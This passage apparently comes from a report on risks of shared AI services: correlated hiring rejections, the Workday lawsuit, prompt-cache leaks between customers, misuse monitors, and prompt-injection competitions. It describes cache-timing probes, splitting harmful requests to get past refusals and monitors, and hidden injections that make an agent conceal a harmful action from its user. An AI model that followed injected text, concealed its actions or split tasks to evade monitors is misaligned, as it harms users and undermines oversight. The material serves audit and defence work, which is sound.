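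The Mallows model always meets both conditions. A model in which each candidate's score has a normally distributed error also meets them, at least when there are three candidates. But under another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking has the same effect as using independent rankings of equal accuracy. In one case with 15 candidates and a different distribution of errors, the second firm did better using the same ranking as the first than using an independent one.

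The loss is also small in the cases that have been worked out. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with three firms in which the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and another with two firms in which the total is about 4% lower. In the example above, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator, and above it, the algorithm's accuracy outweighs the loss of the second evaluation. The paradox is a good reason not to assume that an improvement for one customer is an improvement for all of them together, but it is weak evidence that sharing usually makes hiring worse.

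### The argument over monoculture

Critics of monoculture mostly worry about the applicants. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe algorithms that screen CVs as bottlenecks, narrow places that people have to pass through to reach many opportunities. Following the theorist Joseph Fishkin, they call a bottleneck severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. They argue that relieving severe bottlenecks is urgent, and a bottleneck can be severe even when its criteria are justified.

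In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper, argue that this concern is largely mistaken. Their main argument is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. If two firms hire one person each from three candidates, one candidate is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Suppose we know nothing about the rankings, so every order is equally likely. A given candidate then misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a one-third chance in both cases.

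If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would be hired under separate algorithms than under a shared one. But this assumes that separate algorithms create more jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, other people get the jobs that the 10,000 people wrongly rejected by all five employers miss out on. Joint failure would then change who is unemployed without adding 10,000 people to the total.

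Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole group, such as people of one race. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, a shared one would be worse. If none did, only separate algorithms could leave a whole group without jobs, through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single ranking determines the outcome.

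The argument from a fixed number of jobs is convincing about unemployment, but it doesn't apply to everything an AI service does. If the assistants at several clinics give the same patient the same wrong dose, nobody else gets a better one. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. Even in hiring, the argument doesn't help a suitable applicant whose CV layout the service can't read. Hedden and Raghavan say that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so the same people wouldn't lose every year, but new qualifications make no difference if the document reader drops them.

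Hedden and Raghavan also reject two objections about agency. The first is that a shared algorithm leaves rejected applicants unable to improve their chances. They reply that the algorithm can take account of education and other things people can change, and that making many separate applications tends to favour the wealthy. The second objection is that everyone would try to game a single target. They reply that applicants might also gain by gaming one firm's algorithm if each firm had its own.

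The objections they do accept are about information. Several separate algorithms contain more information about candidates than one does and are more likely to give an unfamiliar candidate a try. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates of each person's quality hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. In other simulations, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned as they went, and those that started with separate information also did better.

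Hedden and Raghavan accept these objections only if the shared algorithm is about as good as each of the separate ones. When they averaged all the separate estimates into one shared estimate, it produced the best hiring results. They doubt that this is practical, since someone would first have to collect every firm's judgement. The invented service does not combine its customers' judgements, so the objections apply to it unless its model is clearly better than whatever its customers would otherwise use.

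Separate judgements aren't fully independent either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a non-native accent. Even without the shared service, all five employers would probably reject more than 1 in 100,000 suitable applicants, so the service shouldn't be blamed for every shared rejection above that rate.

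### Do different models choose alike?

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a customer can avoid shared errors by buying from another provider. In its simulated freight market, 50 companies with goods to send each used a language model to choose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first one with room. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity and lowered them when they had space left.

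When models from all three companies chose from the same set of carriers on the first day, they most often picked the same one, a cheap and reliable firm that received between 19 and 38 of the 50 requests. In the standard version of the market, which used OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers together received an average of 79% of first choices.

The market then partly reversed this concentration. The favourite carrier ran out of capacity, so loads went to others, and in one run the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% when companies chose at random. Slowing the price changes delayed the decline but hardly affected the final share, which suggests that limited capacity caused most of the decline. The shift raised the average price companies paid from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's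 units.

These results partly support Hedden and Raghavan. When a carrier is full, the next company has to look further down its list, as an employer does when a candidate has already taken a job. But the pile-up did harm before it spread out, and it never disappeared completely.

Splitting the companies among the three models had no clear effect on concentration. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left reduced the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the companies' gains. A service that recommends suppliers could do the same, but this wouldn't help an employer that misreads a CV, because that error doesn't depend on capacity.

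All 50 companies used the same prompt template, apart from a stated priority such as low cost or reliability, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day agreement as an upper bound for businesses that build their own systems. They also measured similar choices rather than errors, and choosing a cheap and reliable carrier may be quite reasonable. The freight study cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that also measured choices rather than errors. In that experiment, language models kept choosing alike in games that rewarded them for differing, while people did not. These findings, together with McDermid and colleagues' warning about models trained on the same data, make it risky to assume that two providers' models fail independently. To find out how often they fail on the same cases, an evaluator needs cases with known right answers.

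### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is a prominent legal test of a hiring vendor that serves many employers. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case, according to ITPro. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

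On 22 June 2026, Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended lawsuit, as Black Enterprise reported in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Claims under California's employment law and federal disability law can go ahead. Workday had argued that California's law shouldn't cover applicants and jobs in other states. The plaintiffs allege that the company designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found that sufficient at this stage, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

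In a separate part of the case, which concerns age, the court gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for older applicants to sue together. People who had applied through Workday's platform at age 40 or older since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 did. Workday's November request to end group claims also covers these people, and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them. If the request succeeds, they would have to sue individually. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills' *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

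A table of shared components would help settle part of this dispute by showing which employers had switched on which screening feature. Mobley's many rejections are more unusual if the employers were less selective. If employers turn down 98% of applicants for ordinary reasons, about 13% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get 100 rejections, compared with about 1 person in 38,000 if employers turn down 90%.

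Even a final verdict might provide little evidence about joint failure, because the court has to consider how the software treats the groups named in the lawsuit. Someone whom every employer rejects because of an unusual CV layout may not belong to any of those groups.

### Running the same cases through several deployments

An evaluator can measure joint failure directly by sending the same cases through several customers' configurations and comparing the results case by case. The provider is the obvious choice to organise this, but it needs the customers' permission, as well as a test account for each deployment so that real recruiters don't receive fictional applications.

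The evaluator should choose customers that the same person might deal with, such as the five employers. The evaluator then collects CVs that experts consider suitable for all five jobs, including some with unusual layouts, foreign degrees or career breaks. If the employers have different requirements, the experts have to judge each CV against each employer's requirements, because rejecting an unsuitable CV is not an error. The evaluator then runs each CV through the whole process, from the document reader to each employer's threshold.

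Suppose the evaluator tests 2,000 suitable CVs, and each of five employers wrongly rejects 200. If the errors were independent, the expected number of CVs rejected by all five would be 2,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.02. If the actual number is 40, the joint failure rate is 2% (with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 2.7%), and the ratio of actual to expected joint failures is 2,000. The evaluator should also count the CVs that three or four employers reject, because an applicant with only one or two remaining chances isn't much better off.

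If no CV fails at all five employers, the evaluator still can't conclude that the errors are independent. With no such failures in 2,000 CVs, the upper limit on the joint rate is about 0.15%, which is 150 times the rate for independent errors. Comparing pairs of employers gives more information from the same test. Independence predicts 20 joint rejections for each pair, so 60 would be a clear sign of a common cause even if no CV failed at all five.

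To separate shared errors from hard cases, the evaluator can next run the 2,000 CVs through the same five configurations with another company's model. If each employer still rejects about 200 CVs but only eight are rejected by all five, the difference between 40 and eight is probably due to the original model or to the way it works with the other components. The remaining eight may be hard for any system, or both models may share a weakness.

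The evaluator can then narrow down the cause by replacing one component at a time. For example, they could type out the 40 rejected CVs as plain text to bypass the document reader. If 30 of them now each pass with at least one employer, the reader contributed to those 30 joint failures. Because a model can give different answers to the same CV, the evaluator should first rerun the 40 originals several times to see how many would have passed anyway.

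Someone should also read the CVs that failed everywhere and look for common features, then test new CVs with those features to confirm the pattern. If the provider makes a limit on joint failure a condition of passing, it should apply the limit to fresh cases.

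## Testing for leaks between customers and misuse spread over accounts

Customers of a shared service can affect each other even when they have no applicants or patients in common. Something the bank sends may reach the school through a component they both use, or a fraudster may divide a job among accounts at several customers so that no single customer notices anything wrong. Both problems can occur when every answer is correct, so checking answers for correctness won't reveal them.

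The evaluator looks for leaks by testing isolation, which means that no customer can use its own account to read or alter anything another customer sends. The prompt cache is a good place to start because researchers have worked out how to test it from outside the service.

### What a fast answer can reveal

Before a model starts answering, it processes the whole prompt, which may include pages of instructions and documents. A prompt cache stores the results of that processing. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the service reuses the stored results for the matching part and processes only the rest. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that providers keep these results for about five minutes to 24 hours.

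Reusing a stored result, called a cache hit, shortens the wait before the answer begins. If the bank and the school share a cache, a request from the bank may be unusually fast because the school has just sent the same opening text. The bank could then infer that another customer had sent that text, though not which one.

A hit can be harmful even though the bank must already have the text, because it can confirm that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine and in use (Sun, Cai and colleagues, *KeyPooling*, 2026). For example, a rejected applicant who has obtained what looks like the recruiter's confidential scoring instructions could use a shared cache to check whether they are real.

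### An audit with two accounts

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that uses the speed difference and requires only accounts the tester owns. The null hypothesis is that what one account sends does not affect how quickly the service answers another.

One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the tester records how long the answer takes to begin. For the control group, the tester times prompts of new random letters, which match nothing in the cache. Gu and colleagues collected 250 measurements for each group in random order, so that a busy hour would affect both groups alike. Using random letters also keeps real customers' text out of the test.

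If the null hypothesis is true, the two groups of times differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two groups in the share of answers that have begun by any given moment. If 40% of the control answers and 70% of the others begin within half a second, the gap at that moment is 30 percentage points.

With 250 timings in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least 11 points in the expected direction about once in 20 tests. That threshold would be too low for an audit of many services, because if 20 services all kept their customers apart, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Gu and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 1 in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 27 points. With only 25 timings in each group, the same rate would require a gap of more than 80 points,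 so without the repeated trials the audit would miss a real but moderate difference.

Finding no significant difference in response times doesn't prove that customers are isolated from each other. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its responses, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in the response times. The tester should therefore also send the same text twice from one account. If that produces no detectable hit, the method doesn't work on this service and can't show whether two accounts share a cache.

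Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the difference between hits and misses grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, but faded when the servers were busy. An evaluator should test with long prompts at quiet times, when a leak is easiest to detect.

### What the first audit found

Gu and colleagues ran their audit in September and October 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. They detected caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached text only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

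By contrast, OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can search documents by meaning, shared its cache among all users. OpenAI fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. The researchers know of at least five providers that made changes in response to the audit. The most demanding version of the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for each chat model, so providers can easily afford to repeat it.

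All the accounts belonged to the researchers, so the audit gives no evidence that anyone had spied on a real customer. Gu and colleagues also tried and failed to recover text they did not already know.

### Isolation depends on the route

A model company can keep its own customers apart and still be unable to separate the customers of a business that resells access. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenRouter, which lets businesses use many companies' models through one account. By default, OpenRouter forwards their requests with its own credentials, so the model company sees a single large customer and may let all of OpenRouter's requests share a cache.

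Fahey tested one model from each of three companies in November and December 2025, using response times and the number of cached tokens that some services report with each answer:

| Model company | Separate direct accounts | OpenRouter's credentials | OpenRouter, with each customer's own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Sharing detected from reported tokens | No sharing detected |
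| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing detected from response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Unclear | No sharing detected |

Fahey counts OpenAI as a third case of sharing, but only 4.8% of requests from the second account had a reported hit, far below the study's 50% threshold. Still, random prompts should produce no hits at all, so those few need an explanation. At Groq, the reported tokens clearly showed sharing that an evaluator would have missed using response times alone, so evaluators should use both signals where possible.

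Sun and colleagues' *KeyPooling* uses a shorter test based on reported tokens. It takes four requests from two accounts, A and B:

| Request | Leak | No leak seen | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends new text | No hit | No hit | No hit |
| B sends the same text | Hit | No hit | Either |
| A sends the text again | Hit | Hit | No hit |
| B sends unrelated new text | No hit | No hit | No hit |

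The third request shows whether the service stored the text at all. The fourth guards against a service that reports hits for everything.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five leaked with both companies' models when credentials were shared. Among 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter, the researchers found a leak on at least one route for 12 and no leak on the tested route for one. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested. An evaluator who counted every model without a proven leak as a pass would report 16 passes, although only one of them had any evidence of isolation.

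A single gateway can behave differently from one route to another. In one of the five gateways, the code that connected to OpenAI-style models let two customers share a cache, while the code for Grok models kept their caches separate. This is another reason to record the hosting route in the component table and to test each route.

Some leaks are also intermittent. Of two live relay services built on the same software, one leaked in two of nine valid tests and the other in one of eight. If the true rate is 1 in 8 and the tests are independent, a single test misses the leak 87.5% of the time, and it takes 23 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

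A large reseller may be unable to give every customer a separate cache. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic's direct interface keeps a separate cache for each workspace, and an organisation can have at most 100 workspaces. If the invented provider resold Anthropic's models through one organisation, it could give 99 of its 200 customers their own workspace, but the other 101 would share the last one.

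Alternatively, the provider can attach a label for each customer that the cache takes into account. In a randomised experiment at one model company, there were leaks between two accounts in all five trials with a shared label and in none of five with separate labels. However, the company's documentation did not promise that the label would control access, so a provider that relied on it would need to keep testing.

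The possible harm has also grown since the first audit. In a controlled trial on one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered a planted sequence of eight words, each chosen from a known list of four. This reveals much more than whether someone has sent a known document, though it is still far from reading a stranger's medical question.

### Can a provider share the cache and hide the hits?

The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each customer, which makes some answers slower. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that full separation by user lengthened the wait for the first token by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model and by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model. Gu and colleagues had expected separation to keep many of the benefits of caching because different users rarely begin their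 prompts with the same long text. In the three prompt collections Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%, so the slowdown depends heavily on what customers send.

Researchers have looked for ways to keep some of the sharing. Chu and colleagues' system treats all text as private until software has judged it safe to share. Pennas and colleagues' system shares text until several users reuse it in a suspicious way. A third approach shares everything but delays the fast answers so that they look like slow ones.

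Sun and Xiao show why delaying a cached answer isn't enough to hide the cache hit. A hit saves computing time, so the server can start the next requests in the queue sooner, and those requests can reveal the hit. The researchers replayed real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity and tried to tell whether a text was cached. They measured their advantage, which is the share of cached texts they called "cached" minus the share of uncached texts they called "cached". An advantage of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For texts of 256 tokens or more, it was at least 0.98.

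Random delays help only if they are at least about ten times the time difference. The system designed by Pennas and colleagues marks stored text with an owner, and Sun and Xiao could also detect the effect of those marks, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Their more general result limits what any such design can achieve. Let ε be the leakage a provider allows, measured as how well other accounts can tell whether a customer sent shared text or fresh text. A customer's benefit from text written by k other accounts is then at most on the order of k × ε. If the provider allows no leakage, customers get none of this benefit, and only the provider keeps the savings. This is because an account that can notice its service getting faster thanks to someone else's text has learned something about that text.

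The proof assumes that the time a server needs doesn't depend on the text's content, so it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network. But the argument's basic conclusion seems hard to avoid. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for customers who don't trust each other.

The provider can still share cached text that is already public, such as its own standard instructions and tool descriptions. When Sun and colleagues modelled a cache that was shared up to the end of the public text and separate after that, costs rose by only 1.7% to 2.5%. This looks like a good compromise for the invented service, because all the bank can learn from a hit on the standard text is that somebody else uses it.

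### Marked records in memory and retrieval stores

A leak from a memory or a retrieval store can be much worse than one from a prompt cache, because another customer may receive the actual content. The four-request test works here with small changes. The evaluator replaces the random letters with a marked dummy record, which states an invented fact that no model could produce by chance and no real document contains.

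For example, the evaluator could store a note in the school's test account saying that the spare key to the Tamsin Room is behind a blue clock. They would then ask the bank's assistant where the key is, and ask the school's assistant the same question to confirm that the service stored the note. They would also ask the bank's assistant about a room that doesn't exist. If the bank's assistant mentions the blue clock, the note has leaked. If the school's assistant can't find the note, the test is inconclusive.

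A leak may not show in the answer. The search software might return the school's note to the bank's model, which then doesn't use it because it has nothing to do with banking, so the evaluator should inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answer. It also helps to ask about the note in different words, since these stores usually search by meaning. Some services save memories in the background, so the evaluator should repeat the questions a day later, and again after deleting the note to check whether a copy remains.

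With 200 customers, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 ways for one customer's record to reach another customer. The evaluator can test these together by giving each of 200 test accounts a note that says where the key to the same room is hidden, with a different hiding place in each note. They then ask every account where the key is. These 200 questions are enough to catch a general failure of isolation, but they can miss a leak between one particular pair because the search software returns only the best few matches. Customers whose accounts have unusual settings therefore need separate tests.

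Asana's connector bug, a documented failure of this kind, happened in a live product, so testing once before release would not have been enough. Connectors can also leak in less obvious places. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol that many connectors use, lists risks that include exposed session identifiers and private information entering logs because a tool has too much access.

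The provider can leave the dummy records in place after release and search for them automatically. If a bug exposes a record in one attempt out of ten, 29 independent attempts give a 95% chance of catching it. At one attempt a day, this could take about a month, but at one an hour, the provider would probably find the bug by the second day. A dummy record that turns up in the wrong account is almost certain proof of a leak, so the provider would have to handle it as an incident.

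### Why one conversation is not enough

Misuse spread over accounts is harder to test for, because each request may show no sign of misuse on its own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reported case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every stage of recruitment. Requests for a cover letter or for help with an interview question are ordinary, and the provider could see the fraud only when it looked at many users' requests together.

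Providers look for misuse with a monitor, which is software (often another language model) that flags suspicious requests or answers. Brown and colleagues built a benchmark that measures how much a misuser gains from a well-guarded model by splitting a task into innocent-looking requests, and how well monitors detect such splitting.

To measure the gain, the researchers needed questions that a weak model without safeguards gets wrong, since otherwise a service might be faulted for help that anyone could get from a free model. A well-guarded model also had to refuse the questions, and capable models had to be able to answer them when they didn't refuse. Only about 1% of 4,800 candidate questions met all the conditions, which left 50 questions about biology and some about cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. It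 answered 50.6% correctly when the researchers divided the questions into parts. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, but refusals clearly offered much less protection when the questions were divided.

Brown and colleagues used AUROC, the same measure as for the sepsis model, to score how well the monitors distinguished harmful items from harmless ones. A standard monitor that judged each request separately scored 0.60, barely better than guessing. Training it on examples from the benchmark raised its score to 0.76. The harmless requests were hard to tell from the harmful ones because they came from questions on similar subjects that leading models answer freely.

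The researchers then had the monitor keep up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and judge them together. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model as judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained monitor. False alarms increased for all the monitors when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

This defence works only if the provider can trace all the requests to one user, which is difficult when all of a customer's end users share its account. The recruiter could attach a code to each end user's requests, so the provider could group them without knowing anyone's name. But the same person would have a different code at the bank, so the codes don't help with misuse split between customers.

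### When a monitor should raise the alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores the timing of alerts as well as their accuracy, because an alert is of little use after an agent has sent stolen data, and interrupts innocent work if it arrives before anything has gone wrong. The benchmark has about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contain a harmful task divided into smaller requests, and others contain hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads.

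For each harmful conversation, the researchers marked a window that opened when the agent first committed to a harmful step and closed when it carried out the final goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alert fell inside the window. They compared 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

One of the better monitors read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action. On divided tasks it had an AUROC of 0.95 and flagged 94% of the harmful conversations, but its first alert fell inside the window in only 43% of them. The best timing result with the same underlying model was 50%. Nearly all the mistimed alerts came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

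The same monitor did even better on hidden instructions, with an AUROC of 0.99. A similar monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks instead of the agent's actions scored 0.96 on divided tasks but only 0.52 on hidden instructions. An evaluator who tested it only on divided tasks would have missed this weakness.

These scores are much higher than those in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, but that doesn't mean monitors have improved by as much. Pramod and colleagues' monitors could see what the agent did, and each harmful task stayed within a single conversation. One model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, which may have made the conversations more uniform than real ones.

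Neither benchmark tests whether a monitor can connect requests from several accounts, which is what the invented provider most needs to know. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a monitor that pools everyone's requests may be unable to tell a coordinated group from unrelated customers. Evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities or payment records, could help a provider tell them apart.

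### If one group in 10,000 is malicious

Suppose the provider has a monitor that sorts accounts into possible groups and flags the suspicious ones. It detects 95% of malicious groups and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would be an impressive result on either benchmark. If 1 group in 10,000 is malicious, a million groups would produce these alerts:

| | Groups | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
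| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or 0.94%. For each malicious group it caught, the provider would accuse about 105 harmless ones.

Detecting every malicious group would hardly help, because only 100 of the monitor's 10,099 alerts would be correct, still less than 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless groups. If it flagged 10% of harmless groups, the limit Pramod and colleagues allowed, about 1 alert in 1,000 would be correct. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors but far too high for a service that blocks accounts automatically.

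The number of possible groups grows quickly too. The invented service's 200 customers form 19,900 pairs, so a monitor that checked every pair and wrongly flagged 1% would raise about 199 false alarms. The same customers form 1,313,400 groups of three, which would produce about 13,000 false alarms at the same rate. The provider therefore needs a reason to compare particular accounts, such as a shared payment card, before the monitor reads their requests.

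A second check can make the alerts more useful. If a reviewer with the same error rates checked all 10,094 alerts and made independent mistakes, about 90 malicious groups and 100 harmless ones would still be flagged, so nearly half the remaining alerts would be correct. But the mistakes probably won't be independent if the reviewer reads the same requests. Two accountants asking about the same tax rule may look just as suspicious the second time, so the reviewer needs different information. At ten minutes an alert, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours.

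The evaluator has to measure the two error rates separately. To estimate detection, the provider can spread harmless stand-in tasks over groups of its own test accounts and count how many groups the monitor finds. If the monitor finds 95 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. To estimate false alarms, the evaluator needs real, harmless traffic, because a benchmark contains far more misuse than ordinary traffic does. Showing that the monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1 group in 10,500 would take more than 30,000 independent harmless groups with no alerts.

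### The cost to customers' privacy

To find misuse split between the bank and the clinic, the provider has to read and combine both customers' requests. The clinic's patients may have agreed to the clinic using an outside service to answer their questions, without expecting that service to compare their questions with a bank's. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a "surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and count false alarms as part of its ethical cost. Most of their monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused as soon as the harm began. In real use, staff might then read a conversation that had already ended safely.

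Leaking a history of each user's most suspicious requests would expose more embarrassing material than leaking a random sample of conversations. Nearly all the people in the history are innocent, and it keeps the requests that look worst out of context, such as a question from a patient at the clinic about how many sleeping pills are too many.

The provider can reduce the intrusion by keeping scores instead of text where possible, deleting the rest after a short time, and combining accounts only when separate evidence connects them. Each measure makes some misuse harder to find. If the provider deletes requests after a week, for example, it can't connect parts of a fraud that are a month apart. Checking everyone's identity would make accounts easier to connect, but it would also exclude some legitimate users and give the provider more personal data to protect.

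The provider also has to avoid revealing one customer's information in what it tells another. If it tells the bank that a suspicious request matched one from the clinic, it reveals something the clinic sent and breaks the isolation it promised. It could instead tell each customer only about that customer's own end users. The evaluator can check this by triggering an alert with dummy requests in two test accounts, then searching each account's notices for anything that came from the other.

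## Attacking the components that all customers share

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, such as a hidden line in a CV that takes over a recruiter's assistant. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A direct injection comes from the end user, who types instructions into the chat to override the customer's system prompt. An indirect injection sits in third-party material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a CV.

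A language model reads its instructions and documents as one stream of text. Developers label each part with its source and train the model to rank the customer's instructions above the end user's, and both above anything in a document. But the model learns this ranking only from examples, so an attacker can still take control of it with a carefully written document.

### How separate customers help an attacker

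One injection can reach many customers without extra work by the attacker. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. A job applicant who puts an injection in a CV and sends it to 50 employers has similar reach.

An attacker can also refine an attack by testing it on a small customer that keeps no record of odd documents, then send only the finished version to the bank. The attacker may not even need another customer to practise on, since anyone who can open an account with the provider can build an imitation of the bank's assistant from the same model, filter and document reader, and test attacks on that.

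Attempts also look harmless when each customer sees only a few. Suppose each of the 200 customers raises an alarm at the fifth suspicious document in a day. An attacker can send four to each, or 800 a day, without setting off any alarm. The provider could add up the attempts on its direct route, but only if it looks for hostile documents across accounts.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, such as an assistant that had to keep a patient's medical records from other people. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and every model failed repeatedly.

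Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was wider when the goal was to make the model take a forbidden action (36.8% versus 4.2%). These rates are higher than 3.4% because they count sessions, which could apparently include several attempts.

The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on a different model. One template, reused with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

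These results are for models from early 2025 and are too pessimistic for the best models released since. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the 4,700 attacks because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

### The competition reported in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, held in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

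Participants could use only indirect injections and had to hide the result. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for their urgent emails. A hostile email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it.

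The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. A provider's choice of model therefore made a large difference to how exposed all its customers were to these attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

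In the most striking case of transfer, one participant's 63 nearly identical versions of a single template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that one person with one idea could break many kinds of deployment of a shared service. The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those scenarios and models, so they don't show that the template works everywhere. The best strategies also differed among coding, operating a computer screen and using other tools, so an attack that works on the recruiter's assistant may fail on a coding assistant.

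Both sets of transfer tests mainly checked whether an attack on one model would work on another. Most of the invented service's customers share a model, so attacks may transfer more easily between those customers. But even on the same model, an attack that had worked once often failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran it again.

### Why the two success rates can't be compared

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
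|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Injections | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Length of attack | One or more turns | One turn |
| Attacker had to hide the harm | No | Yes |
| Published rates count | Successes per session | Successes per attempt |

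We can't tell from the similar shares of successful attempts, 3.4% and 3.2%, whether models improved, because the competitions differed. Attackers in the later one had to hide the harm and had only one turn, which lowered their success rate. They also used only indirect injections, the more successful kind in 2025, which raised it. The models and scenarios were different too.

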